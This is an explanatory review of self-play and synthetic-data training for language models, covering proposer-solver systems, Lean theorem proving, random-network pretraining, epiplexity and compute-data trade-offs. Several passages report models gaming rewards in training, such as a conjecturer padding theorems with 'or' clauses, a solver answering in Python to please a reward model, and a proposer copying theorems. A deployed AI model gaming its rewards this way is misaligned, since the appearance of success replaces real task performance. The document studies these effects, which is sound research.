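| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

All the training tasks were about programs, yet the 7-billion-parameter Coder model improved most in maths, from 23.9 to 39.1. It scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. That model, which was trained on 57,000 maths problems, still scored higher in maths, at 41.6.

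"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The starting models could already write Python and solve some maths problems because they had trained on huge amounts of human text and code. The general Qwen2.5 7B model finished with a score of 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 of the instruction-following version that Alibaba had already released. Llama gained much less than Qwen models of similar size, and less than the 4.5 points it gained from RL on human-collected problems. Some of Qwen's gain may not depend on the tasks, since a related Qwen model improved at maths even when Clay and colleagues rewarded it at random.

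Learning to propose better tasks added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer unrewarded, the general 7-billion-parameter model still reached 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the Coder model and different tests. Training the proposer too raised the programming score from 55.0 to 56.9, but the maths score barely changed, from 48.0 to 47.7. The solver-only version ran just once, so small differences mean little. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from practising on tasks that the model could write without being trained to propose them.

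Some systems therefore don't train a proposer. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to existing tasks and tends to keep the changed versions that look harder for the current solver. Röpke and colleagues also have the model alter existing maths problems, for example by moving them to a new setting or changing the calculation. They start from a human-made collection and occasionally put some of its problems back so that errors don't build up.

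Filtering the tasks may matter more than tuning the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that removing the task filter caused training to collapse irreversibly, whatever the reward. It also examines systems without a verifier, which reward the solver when its answers agree with one another. Once the solver had settled on a shared wrong answer, corrupted tasks earned higher rewards than sound ones, because agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which extends the two-role design to long, multi-step tasks, discards any task whose completion a program can't check and gives the proposer no reward for it.

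### Language Self-Play: open-ended requests

Running Python code can't grade essays or advice, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a neural network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, played both the Challenger, which wrote requests, and the Solver, which answered them. Training rewarded the Solver for raising the score and the Challenger for lowering it. A penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged the Challenger from writing gibberish.

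Even with the penalty, some runs turned into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that clearly didn't help. The researchers then had the original model score each exchange out of seven, with points for a clear request and a useful answer. They added this score to both players' rewards, so writing a confusing request now lowered the Challenger's reward. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

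GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of varied requests. A copy of the original would win a third of these comparisons, lose a third and tie the rest. The self-play model won 40.6%, against 40.9% for a model trained by ordinary RL on requests from the Alpaca dataset. Alpaca's developers had generated those requests automatically, so the experiment mostly compares two sources of synthetic requests. Running self-play after the ordinary RL raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, but doing so without the extra mark for quality lowered it to 40.0%.

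The improvement was uneven, with large gains on open-ended conversation and losses on some typical chatbot requests. The Challenger's examples also became less realistic. After 500 rounds, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. The Solver's answer described this as probably impossible but still included a design.

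The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and the reward model supplied the standard for a good answer. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's judgement limits the method. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to remove that limit by training the judge along with the other two roles, but the standard is then no longer fixed.

### Self-Guided Self-Play: keeping the problems useful

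These systems often stop improving early. R-Zero trained one copy of a model to pose problems and another to solve them, but it levelled off after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026). In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that in long runs, the model that poses problems learns to earn its reward by making them artificially complicated. They tested a remedy on formal proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used.

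Their method has three roles. The Solver tries to prove 3,323 fixed target theorems, with eight attempts at each per round. For every target it hasn't yet proved, the Conjecturer writes an easier, related theorem for it to practise on. The Guide, a language model that doesn't change during self-play, judges whether the new theorem is relevant and clearly stated. The Conjecturer's reward is:

reward = (1 − p) × Guide's score

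The first part is zero if the Solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of that round. The Guide's score runs from 0 to 8, with up to 5 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A theorem with a very complicated conclusion scores 0 overall. Suppose the Solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for its assumptions. The Conjecturer's reward is then 0.75 × 6, or 4.5.

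Without the Guide, over 80% of the Conjecturer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding irrelevant parts is probably an easy way to make a theorem confusing without making it false. The Solver had more provable theorems to train on than it did with the Guide, but it proved fewer of the targets.

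With the Guide, the Solver kept proving new targets for 200 rounds, or about 6.3 million generated attempts. The researchers estimated the level at which the best of three ordinary RL methods would stop improving, and the Solver passed it in under 80 rounds. They estimated that self-play itself would stop improving at 67.1% of the targets, about 7% above the limit for RL.

The Guide accounts for only a small part of this advantage. Without it, the estimated limit was 65.5%, and the estimates varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers fitted them to random halves of the data. Showing the Conjecturer the unproved targets seems to have mattered more, since a version with neither the targets nor the Guide did no better than ordinary RL. A version with an untrained Conjecturer beat ordinary RL, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems this Conjecturer produced.

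The Solver's training method also affected the Conjecturer. One popular RL algorithm made the Solver write nearly the same proof on every attempt at a given theorem, so it either always succeeded or always failed. The Conjecturer then received zero reward for almost every new theorem and stopped learning.

The trained model has 7 billion parameters, and it proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the small model had made about 1,600 by round 200 and had trained on its successes. The comparison shows how much a long run can improve results on a chosen set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover in general.

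The small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had also been through large-scale RL in Lean before the experiment. Most of the targets were translations of existing maths problems, from school to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run, telling it to mark down flaws they had found in the generated theorems.

### Rewarding tasks that move the solver in a useful direction

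*CompassPlay* describes a more direct way to tell useful tasks from merely difficult ones. The method uses the gradient, which lists how the error on an example would change if each parameter increased slightly. This shows which way training on that example would move the model's parameters. The proposer gets a higher reward when training on its task would move the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems.

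This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in maths when the reference was a set of 32 maths problems and their solutions. In Lean, however, the reference was the solver's proof of a theorem shown in the proposer's prompt, and the proposer learned to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible tasks were nearly identical to the original, and many differed only in the names used. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty largely stopped the copying.

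### Self-play between two random networks

All the systems so far begin with a pretrained language model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two networks whose parameters are random. The generator writes small computer programs, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. Neither network trains on any text, images or sound from the outside world.

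The programs are written in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. Its eight instructions move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a section, read a random byte and output a byte. One program the generator found is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign raises a cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat their contents as long as the cell isn't zero, each time outputting the cell's value and then adding 2, so the program outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a random generator produces working programs. With enough time and memory, the language can express any computation.

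In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the computer runs them along with some earlier programs and some altered copies of successful ones. The learner takes one training step on all the output, and RL makes the generator more likely to write programs like those with the highest rewards.

At first the researchers considered rewarding output that was hard to predict. But a program can make its output as unpredictable as it likes by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They chose a reward based on whether a program extends what the learner has recently managed to learn:

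reward = | sum over all parameters of (gradient × weight × recent movement) |

The gradient is the learner's gradient on that program's output. The recent movement is how far the parameter has shifted over the second half of training so far, and the weight comes from the training algorithm's step sizes.

For example, a learner might have two parameters that have recently moved by +0.3 and +0.1. On output that continues a half-learned pattern, the gradient might be −2 and −1, so increasing both parameters further would reduce the error. If we ignore the weights, multiplying each gradient by its parameter's recent change and adding the results gives −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so the reward is 0.7. On output that the learner already predicts perfectly, the gradient is zero and so is the reward. On random bytes, the gradient might be +1 and −3, which gives 0.3 − 0.3, so the reward is again zero. With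 millions of parameters, the contributions from noise should mostly cancel, though not exactly.

### Predicting text, images and sound

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on data it had never trained on, including web text, small photographs, recorded speech, melodies, computer code and DNA, all converted to bytes. They measured its loss in bits per byte. Treating all 256 byte values as equally likely gives a loss of 8. A learner that has never trained on English can still get below 8 on an English passage by using the bytes and sequences that repeat within it to predict what comes next.

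The loss fell steadily as the researchers used more compute, through larger models, longer training and averaging the predictions of several models. It followed a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, E is the level that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. The exponent α gives the speed of the approach. For text it was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about 25% of the remaining distance to E. The researchers compared their exponents with published ones for models that train directly on each kind of data:

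| Kind of data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Speech or audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Even when the exponents are similar, self-play approaches a higher loss, E, because no amount of it supplies the facts and vocabulary in a particular body of text. In tests of models with a million parameters, the loss on text was 5.34 bits per byte. Someone who knew only how often each character occurs in English could probably do better. The exponents are also imprecise, since two ways of ordering the bytes of the same photographs gave 0.066 and 0.145.

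DNA is an unusual case because the data uses only 8 of the 256 possible byte values, and learning this alone cuts the loss from 8 to 3 bits per byte. A small learner trained on random programs reached 3.02, and self-play lowered this to 2.29.

### Random programs and hand-designed grammars

To test whether the generator's choices helped, the researchers trained other learners on random programs in the same language, and their loss fell much more slowly. Random sampling rarely finds interesting programs. A sample of 164 million included some that produced evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 3, 5, but none that produced Fibonacci numbers or repeated multiplication. The generator found programs for both within 512 rounds. At the same number of new programs per round, random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds.

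They also collected programs from different stages of the generator's training and trained a learner from scratch on each collection. Learners trained on collections that included later programs were better at predicting text, sound and images. The generator's output was therefore useful training data even for a network that hadn't helped to shape it.

Another comparison used grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings by replacing symbols with other symbols, much as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words. The researchers designed a procedure that produces small random grammars and trained learners on the resulting strings. These learners did better than the self-play ones on text and code, which have a similar nested structure, but much worse on images, music and speech.

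Self-play also taught the learner to work out a rule from examples in its input. After enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list with nearly 100% accuracy. When the rule was to add two bytes, it began by copying earlier numbers and became less confident after several mistakes. It got the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the rest after about eight. Learners trained on random programs or grammars couldn't do all six tasks tested.

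It is hard to say how much the reward itself contributed. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that the rewards no longer indicated which programs were useful, the loss on text was 5.96, worse than the 5.34 with the real reward but far better than the 7.75 from random programs. About three quarters of the improvement on text therefore remained without a meaningful reward, perhaps because the system still reused and altered earlier programs. On photographs, just over a third of the improvement remained.

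The trained learner could also serve as a starting point for ordinary training. A model with 24.4 million parameters that started this way needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million. By the end, most of its advantage in loss over a model started from random parameters had disappeared. These figures exclude self-play, which ran for up to 34 billion tokens, though the same learner was used for text, images and audio.

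The largest models had under 25 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at useful sizes. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so the results on those two kinds of data are not a fully independent test. They tuned the random-program baseline in the same way.

### What people still supply

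Even the system that starts from random networks depends on a good deal of human design. Cowsik and colleagues chose the programming language and added ten shortcuts for patterns that human programmers often use, such as clearing a cell, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. They picked the reward after trying several at small scale. The computer that runs the programs acts as the verifier by producing the bytes the learner has to predict.

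The other systems rely on more human input. Python and Lean supply exact answers, but people built both, and Language Self-Play instead uses a trained model of human preferences. All three systems also start with a model trained on human text, so the proposer's first tasks are sensible enough to be worth solving.

People have to design the proposer's reward, whereas AlphaGo Zero's reward came from the rules of Go, which define winning. No such rule defines which problems are worth practising, so researchers have had to learn this by trial and error. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model to build harder programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote programs that just returned the earlier program's result. Extra rewards for complexity and variety made no significant difference. Removing comments from the generated programs to make the tasks harder lowered performance, possibly because the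 comments had given the solver useful hints.

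## Where does the information come from if nobody supplied it?

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a description of AlphaZero's training method fits in a few pages. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person. Two results from information theory seem to show that a calculation can't produce more information than went into it, which would mean the network learned nothing new.

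### Two limits on what processing can add

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having an infection. Finding out for certain would provide one bit of information. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information, I(X; W), between the test result X and the patient's true condition W.

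Now suppose a program turns the result into something else, Y, such as a letter to the patient or a thousand differently worded letters. If the program has no other access to the patient, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

This is the data processing inequality, which holds for any program, including one that makes random choices. Someone who reads all thousand letters still can't judge the patient's condition correctly more than 90% of the time.

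The same limit applies when a model rewrites human text, with W as the facts, X as the text and Y as the rewrites. This is why a model that has lost rare events through model collapse can't recover them from its own output. Self-play seems to provide even less information. In Shannon's theory, only an uncertain outcome can provide information, and the rules of chess are not uncertain. If AlphaZero's random numbers come from a known seed, the program determines every game and every parameter, so the whole training run provides zero bits.

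Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a file, without referring to uncertainty. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and U is a fixed computer that runs it. Choosing a different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce it.

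Processing can add very little complexity either. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. For AlphaZero, x is the rules of chess, f is the training program and f(x) is the finished network. Suppose the rules, the program and the random seed take up 100 kilobytes, and the network has 20 million parameters of 4 bytes each, or 80 megabytes. The network's complexity is then at most about 100 kilobytes, an 800th of its size.

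A short program could play chess perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. Measured by program length, this perfect player could contain less information than AlphaZero's imperfect network.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They point out that both measures assume unlimited compute. The perfect chess program is short, but it would take longer to choose a move than anyone could wait.

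### What a solved endgame adds to the rules

In a chess endgame where White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king, White can force checkmate in at most 16 moves if it is White's turn. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited time wouldn't need to study the endgame.

In a chess endgame with three pieces, if White has about 20 possible moves each turn and Black has about 5, there are roughly 10³¹ ways to play 16 moves. But three pieces on 64 squares, with either side to move, give only 64³ × 2 = 524,288 positions, some of them illegal. A program can therefore solve each position once, working backwards. It finds all the checkmates, then the positions where White can reach one in a single move, then the positions where every Black move leads to one of those, and so on.

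The result is a table of about half a megabyte. Its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since the rules and a short program can reproduce it, but a player who has the table can choose a perfect move by looking up about 20 positions. People usually learn instead to shut the enemy king into a shrinking box with the rook while bringing up their own king. This method takes a few sentences to explain and almost no calculation to use, and it isn't stated in the rules of chess.

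Chess has far too many positions to store in a table, so AlphaZero's network has to learn patterns that apply to many of them. The patterns follow from the rules, but the computer had to play millions of games to find them.

Scientists use computation in a similar way. Physicists know the equations for a particle collision but still run simulations to see what a detector should record. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes this as turning implicit structure into a form that a limited learner can use.

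The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one older measure of the difference, logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps that the shortest program for an object takes to run. The endgame table has more depth than the rules because it takes longer to calculate. But a long calculation can also produce random-looking digits from which a learner can learn nothing, so depth doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

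### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. The definition considers every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit T. Using such a program, someone could send a dataset X in two parts: the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and then the data in a code based on the program's predictions. The better the predictions, the shorter the second part. The best program, P\*, is the one that minimises the expected total:

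|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

E is the average over the datasets the source might produce. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P\*|. The remaining part, E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to the learner.

Suppose a source produces datasets of 1,000 bits. A 20-bit program treats the bits as coin flips, for a total of 1,020 bits. A 200-bit program describes a pattern and leaves only 500 bits unpredictable, for a total of 700. If the 200-bit program is the best that runs within the time limit, the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500. If it runs too slowly and the 20-bit program is the best alternative, the epiplexity falls to 20 and the entropy rises to 1,000. A learner with less compute can therefore find less structure in the same data.

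A pseudorandom generator shows why the two parts need separating. It might expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still 128 bits, but if the generator is secure, no fast program can tell the output from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that in that case the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so the computation has created apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn.

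### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much each one has learned from its training loss. Their simpler estimate is

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on each example when first seen − loss of the final model on that example)

On a graph, this is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the average losses on six successive batches of a million tokens each are 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2 bits per token. Subtracting the final loss of 2 from each leaves 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 million bits for the six batches, for an estimate of 7.7 million bits.

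Simple or random data gives a much lower estimate. On a repeating pattern, the loss might fall from 6 to 0 within 10,000 tokens, so the estimate would be at most 60,000 bits. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

To apply the definition, the researchers try different model sizes and amounts of training, and choose the combination with the shortest total description for a given compute budget. They acknowledge that the loss-curve method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't necessarily a bound, and the program it describes might not run within the time limit.

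The more careful method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. It usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method, whose estimates are typically several times larger. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### Three rules of equal length

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to write down any rule.

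The researchers used rows of 64 cells, ran three rules for 48 steps each, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They calculated the results below for 100 million tokens of output:

| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour is 0 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | its left neighbour is 1, or it or its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Doesn't fall | High | Low |
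| 54 | it is 1, or at least one neighbour is 1, but not both | Keeps falling with more compute | Medium | High |

Rule 15 flips every value and moves it one cell to the right, so after 48 steps the row has its original values, shifted 48 cells. Rule 30's output was effectively noise for these models, although a learner that applied the rule 48 times would predict it perfectly. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, and the models kept learning about them.

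All three programs are about the same length and take about the same compute to run, so neither length nor compute explains why only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The amount of compute used to generate synthetic data is therefore, alone, a poor guide to the value of the examples.

More compute can also reduce the structure a learner needs. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted row 64 directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. Up to a certain amount of compute, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose with compute. Above that amount, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave a shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped. The researchers think that these models had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly and no longer needed the patterns. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited compute would not need the patterns AlphaZero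 learned.

A learner may need more structure than the program that generated its data. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but the reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues created a similar problem by hiding up to five cells of the starting row from a model that had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. As they hid more cells, epiplexity increased and the training compute needed grew exponentially, as it would if the model were learning to test every possible combination of hidden values.

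### When more structure doesn't help

Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model may learn a great deal of structure that the task doesn't need.

In their own chess experiment, they trained models on the same games in two formats. One format listed the moves before the final position, so the model could predict the position just by following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the models trained that way were significantly better at judging which side was ahead, but the order made no difference on chess puzzles.

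Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two datasets to separate total structure from useful structure. Every sequence had a long background pattern and a short signal at the end. The first dataset had a rich background but an informative signal in only 10% of sequences, while the second had a simpler background and an informative signal in 95%. A score for total structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but training on the second gave better task accuracy in two of them. The score used the model's loss on unseen data, so the result supports the warning but doesn't test epiplexity directly.

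In less artificial settings, epiplexity seems to have some predictive value. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks. With only five data points, this is suggestive at best. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose the training mix for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for an existing selection method and 42.2% for sampling sources in proportion to their size.

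They also tried generating data this way. One copy of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, wrote text for another copy to train on. RL rewarded the writer when the training helped the other copy predict all the text written so far. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the trained copy averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But text from a writer that never changed raised the score to 76.0, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the epiplexity reward. Much of the gain also came from a single grammar test on which the original model's scores varied widely between runs.

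When both networks started from random parameters, the extra training made essentially no difference. GPT-2 had learned from human text, and generating more text couldn't give it new facts about the world. If the improvement is real, the extra computation probably made what GPT-2 had already learned easier to use.

### What no calculation can supply

Everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules, but most facts don't follow from anything a computer already has. A model could work through all of medical science and still not know whether a particular patient has an infection. Facts like this are called contingent information. They are about a particular world or source, and nobody can work them out from general rules. Even the rules of chess are contingent, since nobody could calculate that people decided to move bishops diagonally.

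Suppose a program could print every possible front page for yesterday's newspaper. The real one would be among them, but picking it out would require as much information as the news itself. Similarly, a perfect simulation of physics can show how a world would develop from a given starting state, but someone has to measure the starting state of our world.

Cowsik and colleagues call the other part universal predictive structure. It consists of regularities that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying, nesting and repetition. They pretrained a learner on the output of programs that another network wrote, and the learner could improve at predicting English without reading any because English contains these regularities too.

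They express the split by changing a well-known formula for a language model's loss, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. Cowsik and colleagues replace the data term with two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

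D_c is the effective amount of contingent information, and D_u is the effective amount of universal structure. Suppose that, for a very large model, E is 1 bit, the contingent term is 3 bits and the universal term is 1 bit, for a total loss of 5 bits. If self-play halves the universal term, the loss falls to 4.5 bits. More self-play can reduce the loss further, but never below 4 bits, because the contingent term stays at 3. Only information about the source can reduce that term, although some of that information can come from the prompt, for example when a model reads the first half of an article before predicting the rest.

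The formula can also be used to classify synthetic data by which term it increases. Abstract programs add to D_u. Yang and colleagues' method of restating a small document collection raises the effective D_c by making more of the collection's contingent information available to the model. Generated reasoning about a document may increase both.

The researchers measured only the total loss, not D_c or D_u separately. They assumed that the two contribute separate terms, that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, and that both quantities grow as powers of the amount of ordinary data. A power law like the one they found would follow from these assumptions, but it could also have other causes.

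The loss often fell about as fast with self-play as with direct training, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more human data. They reason that when two terms shrink at different speeds, the slower one eventually determines how fast their sum falls. However, they fitted the rates to total compute, which combines the effects of larger models, longer training and averaging several models. The rates therefore don't isolate the effect of universal structure, even if splitting the loss into these two terms is right.

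### Verifiers that measure something

In RL, a verifier can supply information that the model didn't have, but the source of that information depends on the verifier. When the verifier is the rules of Go, a proof checker or a Python interpreter, the result follows from the model's attempt. A learner with limited compute may be unable to predict that result, but it adds no information about the outside world. A reference answer contains what somebody already worked out, and a preference model reflects what people liked in the past.

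A laboratory instrument is different. Suppose a model proposes recipes for a battery material, and a laboratory makes each one and measures how much charge it holds. The result depends on chemistry that may not appear in any text. If R is the measurement, W is the fact of interest and Y is the training data made from the old data X and the measurement, the limit becomes

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X, R; W)

The data processing inequality still holds, but there is now more information to process. For the patient with a possible infection, a thousand rewrites of one test result provide at most 0.53 bits, while a second test with independent errors raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

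The amount of information in a pass-or-fail score depends on how predictable it is. With a chance of success p, an error-free score provides on average

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

An error-free score provides 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. It provides none when success is certain or impossible, just as GRPO's advantages are all zero when every attempt gets the same result. Errors in the score reduce these amounts. If the model succeeds half the time and the score is wrong 10% of the time, each score provides 0.53 bits, the same as the patient's test.

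A program can use compute to choose better measurements. Suppose a machine has 1,024 parts, exactly one is faulty, and an engineer can test any group of parts together. Testing one part at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A program that always tests half of the remaining parts needs only 10. No program can guarantee finding the fault with fewer, however much compute it uses, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

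## How much data does compute buy, and what can it not buy?

How well compute can substitute for data varies a great deal. In a board game, a developer can keep generating new games for as long as compute is available. With a fixed collection of human text, each extra round of computation yields less than the last. In RL on checkable tasks, generating rollouts takes only compute, but somebody has to supply the tasks and the verifiers.

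### The price of strength in board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

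If every tenfold increase adds c points, a program with r times its opponent's compute should score

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + r^(−c/400))

With c = 500 and r = 2, this comes to about 0.70, which Jones rounds to winning two thirds of the time. A gain of 400 points would give exactly two thirds, as would a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents against the same 400-point gain, because independent attempts gain exactly that much from ten times the compute.

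In two other games, extra compute improved play less than it did in Hex. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. In both games, ten times the compute added about 220 Elo points. At that rate, a program with twice the compute would score about 59% against the original, and it would need about 3.5 times the compute to score two thirds. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, but they suggest that the reason may be the type of game or that Jones varied the networks' depth as well as their width.

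Most of this compute went into producing games. Neumann and Gros ran about 2,000 network evaluations for every backward pass in training. By the rule of thumb used earlier, producing games took nearly 700 times as much compute as training on them, compared with an estimated 360 times for AlphaGo Zero. They also found that larger networks played better after training on the same number of positions, so a developer can use compute to get more out of each game as well as to play more games. In their experiments, the best use of ten times the compute included a network about four times as large.

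Harder games also need more compute. In Hex, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Learning to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board took just under 3 hours on one graphics card. If the same rate held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, that card would need almost 100,000 years. This extrapolation goes far beyond the boards Jones tested, and a program can beat every human long before it plays perfectly.

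Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play, until the search was down to a single position. Search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. But search has to be repeated for every move, so longer training is more worthwhile for a program that will play millions of games.

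### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The paper examines how good a language model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text.

Repeating the text and enlarging the network both helped at first, but eventually the networks overfitted and their loss on new text rose. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero much like the last term in AlphaGo Zero's loss, fixed this. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual strength. Ensembling, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, helped even more. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers' estimate for a single network of unlimited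 size.

The paper expresses each improvement as the amount of text the standard recipe would have needed to match it. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter networks did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size.

Even the smaller saving takes a lot of compute. If each of the five networks read the text 16 times, as the researchers' rule of thumb suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. A compute-efficient run on 200 million tokens, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. But the factor of 3.75 understates how much data the extra compute saved, because the standard recipe in the comparison also repeats the text and uses oversized networks.

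The final model doesn't have to be large. The researchers had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on that text and the original, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A student trained with a single teacher of the same size also beat that teacher. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because neither network had extracted all the information in the original text.

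In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second task to each training step: predicting the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. The task requires a second pass through the network, and they estimate that it helps as much as having 1.3 times as much text, on top of the benefit from strong weight decay.

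| Use of the extra compute | Equivalent amount of human text |
|---|---|
| One network with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times |
| Five such networks, averaged | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |
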